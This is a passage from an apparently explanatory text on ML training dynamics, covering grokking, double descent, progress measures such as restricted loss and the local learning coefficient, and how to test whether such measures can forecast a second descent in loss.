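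For tasks like these, a developer has a simpler clue, which is that a plateau at chance level is far above the lowest possible loss. That minimum is zero because the input fully determines the answer. With ordinary text the minimum is unknown, so a plateau is harder to interpret.

### Smooth curves as sums of small jumps

If individual skills appear abruptly, why is the loss curve of a language model usually smooth? Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that the curve averages over a very large number of small jumps. In their model, a network either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used skills first. If the *k*-th skill matters for a share of examples proportional to 1/*k*^(α + 1), the loss after learning *n* skills is approximately

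*L* = *a* + *B*/*n*^α

where *a* is the loss with every skill and *B* is a constant. This is a power law, like the terms in the Chinchilla formula, even though every step towards it is a jump.

One test of the idea used an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks and α = 0.4. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether a particular three of 100 bits contained an odd number of ones. Loss on a single subtask stayed on a plateau and then dropped, but the drops came at different times, so the average fell smoothly. The most common subtask made up about 35% of the examples, the tenth most common about 1.4% and the hundredth about 0.05%. Solving the hundredth subtask would therefore hardly change the average loss, even if the loss on its own examples dropped abruptly.

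The evidence from real language models is more mixed. Michaud and colleagues followed the loss on individual tokens across the Pythia models, from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting token embeddings). The loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. This fits the theory if most tokens depend on several skills, but it also fits gradual learning.

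Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method called POLCA to separate skills that affect the same token. It divides each change in loss by example and by the direction in which the weights moved:

change in loss ≈ slope of the loss in that direction × distance moved + a correction for curvature

For instance, a change in the model's parameters might lower the loss on a token by 0.020 along one direction and raise it by 0.019 along another. The ordinary loss curve would fall by only 0.001. POLCA measures the two effects separately, then groups tokens whose losses change in the same direction at similar times.

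The first test of POLCA used a model with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits by position, but didn't separate the cases that required carrying a one. In the purest of these groups, 51% of the tokens involved a carry, compared with 97% in the purest POLCA group. In 35.5% of the POLCA groups, the sharpest change in learning came after the average loss had levelled off at around 1,000 updates. This happened in none of the groups based on ordinary loss. The measure records when the change happened but not its size, so it doesn't show how much learning the average loss concealed.

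In a model with 40 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, many groups matched recognisable kinds of text, such as places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause. The method has not yet been applied to large models. It needs frequent checkpoints and curvature calculations that take a lot of compute, although Kangaslahti and colleagues think that choosing the directions with less compute would work almost as well.

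### The rise that falling steps cannot explain

If learning each skill lowers the loss on some examples and leaves the rest unchanged, the average loss can plateau or drop suddenly, but it can't rise. The small-jumps account can therefore explain why a model may be learning while its loss curve looks flat, but not why the loss rises during double descent.

The research behind it also leaves out much of the evidence about rising loss. When Michaud and colleagues trained on repeated data, they recorded each network at its lowest test loss, which excludes any later rise. Kangaslahti and colleagues discarded directions in which the average loss increased over training. From each remaining direction, they also dropped tokens whose loss increased, on average 47% of the tokens in the addition model and 53% in the Wikipedia model. They did this to focus on learning rather than oscillation, but it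 would also remove damage from memorisation.

The loss can peak only if some of its parts get worse, as in the sums of U-shaped curves that Heckel and Yilmaz describe. Those parts must also get worse at about the same time, or continuing improvements elsewhere would hide the damage. Label noise might cause this if most wrong labels are about equally hard to memorise. The network would then fit them over a fairly short period, while it learned useful patterns, some easy and some very hard, throughout the run. Applying POLCA without its filter to a network trained on noisy labels would test this idea directly.

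### Delayed generalisation in language-model pretraining

Most grokking experiments use small artificial datasets, and Jeffares and van der Schaar report that attempts to observe the standard effect in realistic settings had failed. Two groups have since looked for a similar effect in language model pretraining, the main stage in which models learn to predict general text. Both had to adapt the definition of grokking, because a model that sees each passage about once has no fixed training set to fit before it generalises.

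Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a training passage as memorised once its loss stayed low and close to its final value. To measure generalisation, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge. They matched groups of training passages with groups of similar test questions. In the matched groups they examined, test accuracy jumped well after the loss on the training passages had levelled off.

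The jumps in accuracy are weak evidence because Li and colleagues grouped the questions by the checkpoint from which the model always answered them correctly. The model must therefore have answered every question in a group wrongly at the previous checkpoint, so the group's accuracy rises from 0% to 100% by construction. The delay is more informative, but Li and colleagues concentrated on passages that the model had memorised early, which makes a long delay easier to find. A low, stable loss doesn't prove memorisation, because a model can also predict a passage well by applying what it learned from others.

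They also looked for a signal inside the model. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, and the routes for different passages became more alike after the loss on those passages had levelled off. The differences between routes had a correlation of −0.93 to −0.98 with test accuracy, while the correlation for training loss ranged from −0.07 to 0.79. But the comparison used at most ten checkpoints and left out those before accuracy began its sustained rise, so almost anything that changed steadily over the rest of the run would have correlated strongly with accuracy.

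Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, criticise this study for its fine-tuning step and for defining grokking by training loss alone. They trained models of 35 to 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 updates and tested them on sentence pairs such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert". A model passed if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. They compared results on pairs whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text with results on the other pairs.

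In five kinds of grammar, the 60-million-parameter models reached 80% accuracy on the familiar phrases 100 to 900 updates earlier than on the unfamiliar ones. Overall training loss fell smoothly throughout and didn't show when the models began to generalise each kind of grammar. The improvement also appeared in the difference between the two sentences' log-probabilities, so it wasn't just a result of scoring answers as right or wrong.

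The delay is much shorter than in the division task, and it may have a simpler cause. Phrases that occur in the training text probably contain words that are more common, which a model learns sooner whether or not it has seen the exact phrase. Muckatira and colleagues compared their results with 1,000 random divisions of the sentence pairs, but these divisions matched the two groups only in size, not in word frequency. A stronger test would insert randomly chosen phrases into the training text and measure how much later the model learned the ones left out.

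## Whether measuring internal change restores a smooth picture

When a loss curve is flat or changes direction, something inside the network may still be changing steadily. Researchers have therefore looked for progress measures, quantities computed from a network's internals that track a change before the loss does or apart from it. People who hope that such measures will restore a smooth picture may be hoping for any of three things:

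- **Decomposition:** after training, a jagged curve can be split into parts that change smoothly.
- **A better axis:** the second descent disappears when error is plotted against a better measure of complexity than parameters or epochs.
- **Forecasting:** a measurement made during training can reveal that a later improvement is coming.

Only forecasting helps a developer decide whether to stop a run in progress. Decomposition explains runs that have finished. Examples are the quiet features and POLCA groups of the previous section, and Heckel and Yilmaz's separate error curves for features learned at different speeds. A better axis helps a developer choose a model size only if they can work out where an untrained model would fall on it.

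### Taking a finished network apart

The best-known decomposition comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and strong weight decay. The network soon fitted its training pairs but generalised to the others only after about 10,000 epochs, a delay known as grokking.

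They then worked out how the finished network adds. It treats numbers as positions on a circle, so that adding becomes rotating, and it does this at several frequencies *k*, with *wₖ* = 2π*k*/113:

1. It converts the inputs *a* and *b* into the sines and cosines of *wₖa* and *wₖb*.
2. It combines them with trigonometric identities, such as cos(*wₖ*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wₖa*)cos(*wₖb*) − sin(*wₖa*)sin(*wₖb*).
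3. It scores each possible answer *c* by adding up cos(*wₖ*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) over the frequencies.

The correct answer gets the highest score because the cosine of zero is 1. The main network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would barely separate the correct answer from some wrong ones. With only *k* = 14, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and that wrong answer scores about 1.4.

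To check this account, Nanda and colleagues used a Fourier transform, which rewrites a pattern as a sum of waves. Removing every wave from the network's output except those at the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. Removing the ten internal directions that carry the five sines and cosines raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly. The network therefore relies almost entirely on this method.

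They used the five frequencies to define two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the waves at those frequencies (and a constant) remain, so it shows how well the general method works alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those waves are removed, so it shows how well the network could do by memorisation. The two measures divide training into three phases:

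| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat | Begins to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

A circuit is a group of network parts that together carry out a computation. During the second phase, the network comes to rely on the addition circuit even for pairs it has memorised, so removing the circuit does increasing damage. Test accuracy jumps only during cleanup, when weight decay removes the memorised answers. The decomposition succeeds because it explains the sudden jump as a gradual build-up of the circuit followed by the removal of the memorised answers.

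Restricted loss began to fall thousands of epochs before test loss did, which would have been a valuable warning. But nobody could have computed it at the time, because the five frequencies came from the finished network. Two other measurements in the same experiment require less knowledge:

- The Gini coefficient of the Fourier components measures how far the weights are concentrated in a few frequencies, without specifying which ones. It rose sharply only during cleanup, so it gave little warning.
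- The sum of squared weights requires no knowledge of the method at all, and it fell smoothly during circuit formation. However, weight decay can also shrink the weights of a network that never generalises. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, also reproduced a case of grokking in which the weights grow.

Nanda and colleagues acknowledge they have no general way to predict when the jump will come. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers still typically derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

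Understanding a mechanism can still lead to successful predictions. The survey describes work by Varma and colleagues, who explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a general one that is more efficient under weight decay. They predicted, and then observed, that a network that has grokked can return to memorising if training continues on a much smaller dataset. They also predicted that some dataset sizes would lead to late but only partial generalisation. These predictions concern the effect of changing the amount of data, and a developer cannot use them to tell when a particular run will improve.

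### From stored examples to general features

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, looked inside networks on both sides of a double-descent peak over the amount of training data. Each artificial example had 10,000 features, and each feature was zero with probability 0.999, so about ten were active at a time. The network had to compress an example *x* into two numbers and then rebuild it:

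*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*Wᵀh* + *b*)

Here *W* is a table of weights, *b* is a set of constants, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Two numbers can't hold 10,000 independent features, but few features are active at once, so a network can store several as overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

To find out what the network had stored, they calculated how much of the two-dimensional space each training example had to itself:

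*Dᵢ* = ‖*hᵢ*‖² / Σⱼ(*ĥᵢ* · *hⱼ*)²

Here *hᵢ* is the pair of numbers for example *i*, *ĥᵢ* is the same vector scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all the examples, including *i*. An example that overlaps with no other has a dimensionality of 1. If *T* examples are evenly spaced around a circle, each has a dimensionality of 2/*T*, which is 0.4 for a pentagon. They calculated the same quantity for the features, using the columns of *W*.

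With few training examples, the network arranged the examples as the corners of a regular polygon, while the features formed no clear pattern. With many examples, five of the features formed a pentagon and the network largely ignored the rest. It was then storing features that also occur in new examples, rather than individual training examples. Between these extremes, test loss rose and then fell as the number of examples increased.

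The bump appeared without any label noise, since the target was the input. Henighan and colleagues attribute the bump to the unavoidable error from compression. This agrees with the regression account of peaks that appear when every label is correct.

This only partly succeeds as a decomposition. The two ends of the curve have simple descriptions, but Henighan and colleagues call the middle "messier and harder to interpret", and the vectors there vary widely in length. The internal picture is therefore least clear in the range where more data makes the result worse, which is where a developer would most need it.

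Two outside researchers repeated the work in comments published alongside it. Marius Hobbhahn found double descent with a tenth as many features and lower sparsity, and with other loss functions. Adam Jermyn followed the original settings and found the same three ranges, but at different dataset sizes. The middle range began at about 100 examples instead of 700, and general features appeared at 20,000 instead of 5,000. His test loss reached 5,000 in the middle range, compared with about 1.01 in the original. Neither he nor Henighan and colleagues could explain the differences. The pattern is reproducible, but its position and height seem to depend on details that nobody has identified.

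Jermyn also found that changing how often features occurred moved the transition to general features, but changing the weight decay didn't. Networks learned general features once each feature had appeared about ten times in the training set. For a feature present in one example out of 1,000, that means about 10,000 examples, which lies between the transitions in the two sets of experiments.

This rule is closer to a forecast than anything in the addition experiment. For a feature that appears in one in 50,000 examples, it gives a transition at about 500,000 examples. But it concerns the amount of data, not the length of training, and it requires knowing the features and their frequencies beforehand. The transitions also lined up less neatly in networks with more than two hidden dimensions.

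Jermyn also repeated one example five times in a training set of 30,000. The network stored that example alongside four general features and suppressed the fifth feature. This shows on a small scale the harm that Hernandez and colleagues found when language models memorised repeated text.

### A different horizontal axis

Parameter count may be the wrong measure of complexity to plot error against. In *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023), Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar examined the decision tree, boosting and linear regression experiments in the 2018 paper that named double descent. They found that in every case, the peak appeared exactly where the method of adding parameters changed.

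The clearest case is the decision tree, which sorts examples into groups called leaves and predicts the average answer in each. Belkin and colleagues gave a single tree more leaves until it reached its maximum, then added more trees and averaged their predictions. Error has a U or L shape as leaves are added and only falls as trees are added. The double descent comes from joining these two curves, and Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak by switching from leaves to trees at a different point.

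The switch in linear regression is harder to see. Past the interpolation threshold, the smallest-norm solution still fits no more directions than there are examples, and the extra features only improve the choice of directions. When Curth and colleagues varied the number and choice of directions separately, they produced a second descent even in models that never fit their training data exactly, so the peak in this setting doesn't have to occur at the interpolation threshold.

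To put all these models on one scale, they used the effective number of parameters. Each model's prediction for an input *x* is a weighted sum of the *n* training answers:

prediction = *s*₁(*x*)*y*₁ + *s*₂(*x*)*y*₂ + … + *sₙ*(*x*)*yₙ*

effective number = *n* × average of (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *sₙ*²)

The average runs over a chosen set of inputs. Suppose a method predicts by averaging the answers of the five nearest examples out of 100. Each of the five has a weight of 1/5, so the squared weights add up to 1/5 and the effective number is 20. A method that copies the single nearest answer has an effective number of 100, because it does no averaging.

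The effective number can be very different for training inputs and new ones. The table gives it for the regression problem used earlier to compare sizes, which has 100 examples and an answer that depends equally on 200 features. The values for new inputs are large-sample approximations.

| Features used | Effective number, training inputs | Effective number, new inputs | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
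| 20 | 20 | 25 | 5.9 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 8.5 |
| 80 | 80 | 400 | 19.0 |
| 120 | 100 | 500 | 17.5 |
| 150 | 100 | 200 | 7.0 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 3.5 |

Past the threshold, the effective number of parameters for new inputs falls as features are added. When error is plotted against this number, the right-hand side of the double-descent curve folds back over the left, and error rises with it on both sides. Curth and colleagues found the same folding in their experiments with trees, boosting and regression, so for these methods, plotting error against the effective number of parameters removes the second descent.

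However, the folded curve has two branches, and the effective number doesn't determine which is lower. The models with 50 and 200 features both have an effective number of 100, but the larger one has the lower error. In the first regression example, where the answer depended only on the features in the model, the smaller one did better, with an excess risk of 1.0 compared with 3.5. The effective number is the same in both problems because in linear regression it depends only on the inputs.

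The folding is also less surprising than it looks, because the new axis measures the part of the error that caused the peak. The squared weights determine how much of the noise in the training answers reaches a prediction, so for new inputs the effective number is *n* times the variance of the predictions, divided by the variance of the noise. The folded curve is therefore another form of the regression account and doesn't provide separate evidence for it.

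In linear regression, a developer could still use the effective number to find the peak from the inputs alone. This would show which sizes to avoid, but not whether sizes beyond the peak are better than those before it.

### Why the new axis does not help with stopping

The effective number also applies to training time, because gradient descent on a linear regression makes every prediction a weighted sum of the training answers. In the earlier example with one fast and one slow feature, it is the sum over both features of (1 − *r*)², where *r* is the fraction of the feature still to be learned. The first three rows of the table are the error's first minimum, its peak and its second minimum:

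| Step | Effective number | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.56 | 2.82 |
| 58 | 0.90 | 2.89 |
| 1,047 | 1.48 | 1.69 |
| 5,000 | 1.99 | 1.99 |

The effective number of parameters rises throughout training towards 2, the number of features. Plotting loss against it instead of training steps therefore changes the spacing of the points but not their order, so the second descent remains. At least in this example, using effective parameters restores a smooth curve for model size but not for training time.

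Curth and colleagues left deep networks for later work. Jeffares and colleagues extended the measure to small networks by treating each weight update as approximately linear and adding up the updates. They trained networks with one hidden layer to distinguish cats from dogs. As width increased past the threshold, the effective number of parameters kept rising for training images but fell for test images, as it does in regression.

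They also found that the two effective numbers moved apart during grokking as test error improved. When they delayed generalisation, the numbers moved apart later too. The two changes are correlated in time, but the experiments don't show that the numbers move apart early enough to serve as a warning.

The measure needs no test labels, which makes it attractive for monitoring. But it needs the gradient of the prediction for every training and test example at every update, and Jeffares and colleagues say this computation is probably prohibitive for very large networks. It also relies on small updates, so they had to lower the learning rate to reproduce one example of grokking, which made the effect less extreme. The measure has a more basic limitation for choosing a model size. The effective number of parameters comes from the training run itself, so a developer would have to train the larger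 model to find it.

### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient requires no knowledge of the mechanism a network will learn. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which different weights can produce the same predictions. Around a minimum of the loss, let *V*(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

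*V*(ε) ≈ *c* × ε^λ × (log(1/ε))^(*m* − 1)

where *c* and *m* are constants and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. A low value means that the weights can vary in many ways without raising the loss much.

Suppose a network has only two weights, *u* and *v*, both limited to a small range. If the loss is *u*² + *v*², the low-loss settings form a disc with an area proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If the loss is *u*², *v* is free and λ is 1/2. If the loss is *u*⁴, λ is 1/4. Dividing ε by 100 shrinks the area to 1%, 10% and 32% of its previous size in these three cases. The curvature of the loss at its minimum, a more common measure, is zero both for *u*⁴ and for a loss that doesn't depend on the weights.

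Nobody can calculate the volume directly for a real network, so researchers estimate λ by disturbing the weights. They let them wander randomly near their current values, favouring low loss, and record how much the loss rises on average:

estimated λ = *n*β × (average loss of the nearby weights − loss of the current weights)

*n* is the number of examples, and β controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss.

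In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked this estimate in a language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided training into stages at the points where the estimate briefly stopped changing, then looked for changes in the model that matched these stages.

| Updates | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | To predict the next token from the current one |
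| 900–6,500 | To use word position and predict common sequences of tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | To attend to the previous token, the first part of the induction mechanism |
| 8,500–17,000 | To continue repeated patterns, using completed induction heads |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

Most of the stages matched a recognisable change, and other training runs produced similar divisions. The coefficient has an advantage over restricted loss because it could reveal a stage before anyone knew what the model was learning. But the stages are still a decomposition. Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the coefficient's curve before looking for the pauses, and a pause is hard to recognise until the curve moves again. They also report no second descent in these runs, so we can't tell from the stages whether the coefficient would have revealed one in advance. Despite the word "drives" in the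 title, they leave open for future work whether changes in the coefficient cause changes in the model.

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) measured the coefficient separately for each attention head, a part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. Heads with the same function had similar curves over training. Wang and colleagues warn that the estimate assumes the weights are at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely during training. The true value is also usually unknown, so they trust the ranking of the estimates more than their size.

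### Can the coefficient give a warning?

The best evidence that the coefficient could help with forecasting comes from Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. They trained networks with two layers of weights to add modulo 53 and averaged 100 runs with different random starts. Their estimate of the coefficient used only the training data, yet it closely followed validation loss. The estimate peaked before the networks generalised, then fell as validation accuracy rose.

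A developer with no validation data might find this early signal useful, but one who has such data would learn little that validation loss didn't already show. A simpler estimate of the loss's curvature also peaked before the networks generalised, so the signal doesn't depend on singular learning theory. Developers can recognise a peak only once the coefficient has begun to fall.

There is also no fixed value to wait for. For networks that have learned the general solution, Cullen and colleagues derived the formula

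λ = *K*(3*p* − 1)/2

where *K* is the width and *p* is the modulus. With *p* = 53, this gives about 40,400 for a width of 512 and 80,900 for a width of 1,024. Their experiments confirmed that the final coefficient grows in a straight line with width, although the formula can overestimate its value. A threshold chosen on a small network would therefore be wrong for a larger one unless the developer rescaled it.

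The theory explains which solution the data favour but not when training will reach it. For two solutions that fit the training data equally well, the advantage of the simpler one grows as

(λ₁ − λ₂) × log *n*

If the coefficients differ by 10 and there are 1,000 examples, the advantage is about 69, which makes the simpler solution about *e*⁶⁹ times as probable in a Bayesian analysis. But *n* is the number of examples, not updates, and it stays the same throughout a run. Cullen and colleagues separate the two questions and study the timing only by experiment.

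An informal test in 2026 challenged the idea that the coefficient tracks the formation of circuits by itself. The test used a network that squeezes sparse features into two dimensions, like the one in the superposition experiments. Only about a quarter of 20 runs with identical settings had a clean plateau followed by a sudden jump in how fully the weights used both dimensions. In those runs, the coefficient was higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points. But the features had emerged much earlier, at around update 700, so the coefficient responded to the jump rather than to the features.

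The more damaging result came from a setting where the network kept just two features and no jump occurred. The coefficient drifted about three times as much there as in the standard setting. The critic concluded that the coefficient is useful only for confirming other measurements.

The network in this test was tiny, and total drift is a cruder signal than the pauses that Hoogland and colleagues used. Still, the test included runs where the expected event never happens, which the more favourable studies lack. If the coefficient moves more in those runs than in the others, a rule based on its movement will give many false alarms.

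### Mutual information

de Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025), in *Two-phase perspective on deep learning dynamics*, propose another measure that requires no knowledge of the mechanism. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, in this case how much the activity of a hidden layer reveals about the input. They suggest that a network first fits its training data, which raises the mutual information, and then discards details it doesn't need, which lowers it.

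The experiments used two-layer transformers trained on modular division and on combining rearrangements of five objects. In the division task, training error reached zero at about 5,000 updates, around the same time that mutual information began to fall and test loss began its second descent. Test accuracy reached its maximum at about 100,000 updates. In the rearrangement task, mutual information and test loss both turned downward at around 100,000 updates, and full generalisation again came later.

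Mutual information therefore changed direction long before accuracy peaked, but no earlier than validation loss would have. A developer already tracking validation loss would have gained no time by also tracking mutual information. Both networks generalised in the end, so the experiments can't show whether mutual information falls in networks that never generalise.

De Mello Koch and Ghosh estimated mutual information by sorting each unit's activity into bins. Because a given input always produces the same activity, the mutual information equals the entropy of the binned activity. If a unit's activity is spread evenly over four bins, the value is 2 bits, and it falls to 1 bit if training gathers the activity into two equally full bins. This fall could mean that the network has discarded irrelevant detail or that it has lost useful information. The value also depends on the choice of bins.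 De Mello Koch and Ghosh call their two-phase proposal speculative.

### When internal change is not improvement

A falling coefficient doesn't always mean the model is getting better. The second transformer that Hoogland and colleagues studied had about 50,000 parameters and learned to solve regression problems from examples in its input. Its coefficient fell between updates 40,000 and 320,000, as happens when a network groks. During that period, its predictions kept improving on typical problems but got worse on problems with unusually large inputs. Whether the internal change was an improvement depends on which inputs the model will receive in use.

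Chou and colleagues used a measure that is easier to interpret as better or worse. They projected a network's features onto randomly chosen subspaces and found the smallest number of dimensions at which the classes could still be separated at least half the time. They call this number the critical dimension, and a lower value means that the features separate the classes more robustly. Calculating it requires labelled examples but no knowledge of the mechanism.

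This kind of separability improved gradually before grokking but got steadily worse during the first part of their double-descent example. A developer tracking it in the second case would have had good reason to stop training, although test accuracy later recovered. The measure accurately reflected the network's state at the time but was a poor predictor of its later performance.

Chou and colleagues also tracked whether updates to the final layer suited the training examples better than the test examples. This bias was much larger before grokking than in similar runs without grokking. The comparison is helpful, but they averaged the bias over phases defined by when generalisation began and ended, and nobody knows those times while a run is in progress.

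It is also unclear whether these measures work in large models. The language model of Hoogland and colleagues is more than 600 times smaller than the largest model that Chai and Xiong trained on repeated text, and Nanda and colleagues note that their analysis took a lot of manual work, even for a task solved by a single circuit. In a large model, many circuits may form and decay at once. A single number for the whole network could then stay level while one ability improves and another gets worse, which is the same problem that makes the average loss hard to interpret.

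### A fair test of forecasting

To show that a measure can forecast a second descent, researchers would need to commit to predictions before seeing how the runs end. A fair test could work like this:

1. Train many networks, including some whose error never falls a second time and some whose second minimum is higher than the first.
2. Use one group of runs to choose the measure, its settings and the rule for turning it into a probability. Then apply the rule unchanged to the remaining runs, including wider networks and other noise levels.
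3. Make each forecast at the point where an ordinary patience rule would stop, using only measurements from before that point.
4. Forecast the probability that validation loss will fall below its earlier minimum within a fixed amount of further training, then continue every run for that long.
5. Compare the forecasts with ones based only on the overall frequency of success, and with ones based on the training and validation losses. Include the compute needed for the internal measurements.

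Stephenson and Lee's experiments would be a good starting point, because small changes in label noise and width changed the outcome. Zhang and colleagues' stopping rule, based on optimisation variance, is a partial step, but they compared it only with another patience rule.

A test of a measure must include runs that fail to improve, because a measure can detect nearly every second descent and still be useless. Suppose 40 of 200 runs would improve with further training, and a measure gives a signal in 36 of those 40 and in 32 of the other 160. A run with a signal then has a 53% chance of improving. The break-even probability was 40% in the earlier example that weighed gain against compute, so continuing the runs with a signal would be worthwhile. If the measure instead gave a signal in 64 of the 160 failures, the chance would be only 36%, and the team would do better to ignore it. An experiment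 in which every run eventually generalises can't distinguish these two cases.

The same figures limit how much the team can spend on the measurement. In that example, continuing a run cost $600 and a successful second descent was worth $1,500. Continuing the 68 runs with a signal would cost $40,800 and bring in $54,000, a gain of $13,200, or $66 for each of the 200 runs. If the measure cost more than $66 per run to compute, the team would be better off stopping every run on time.
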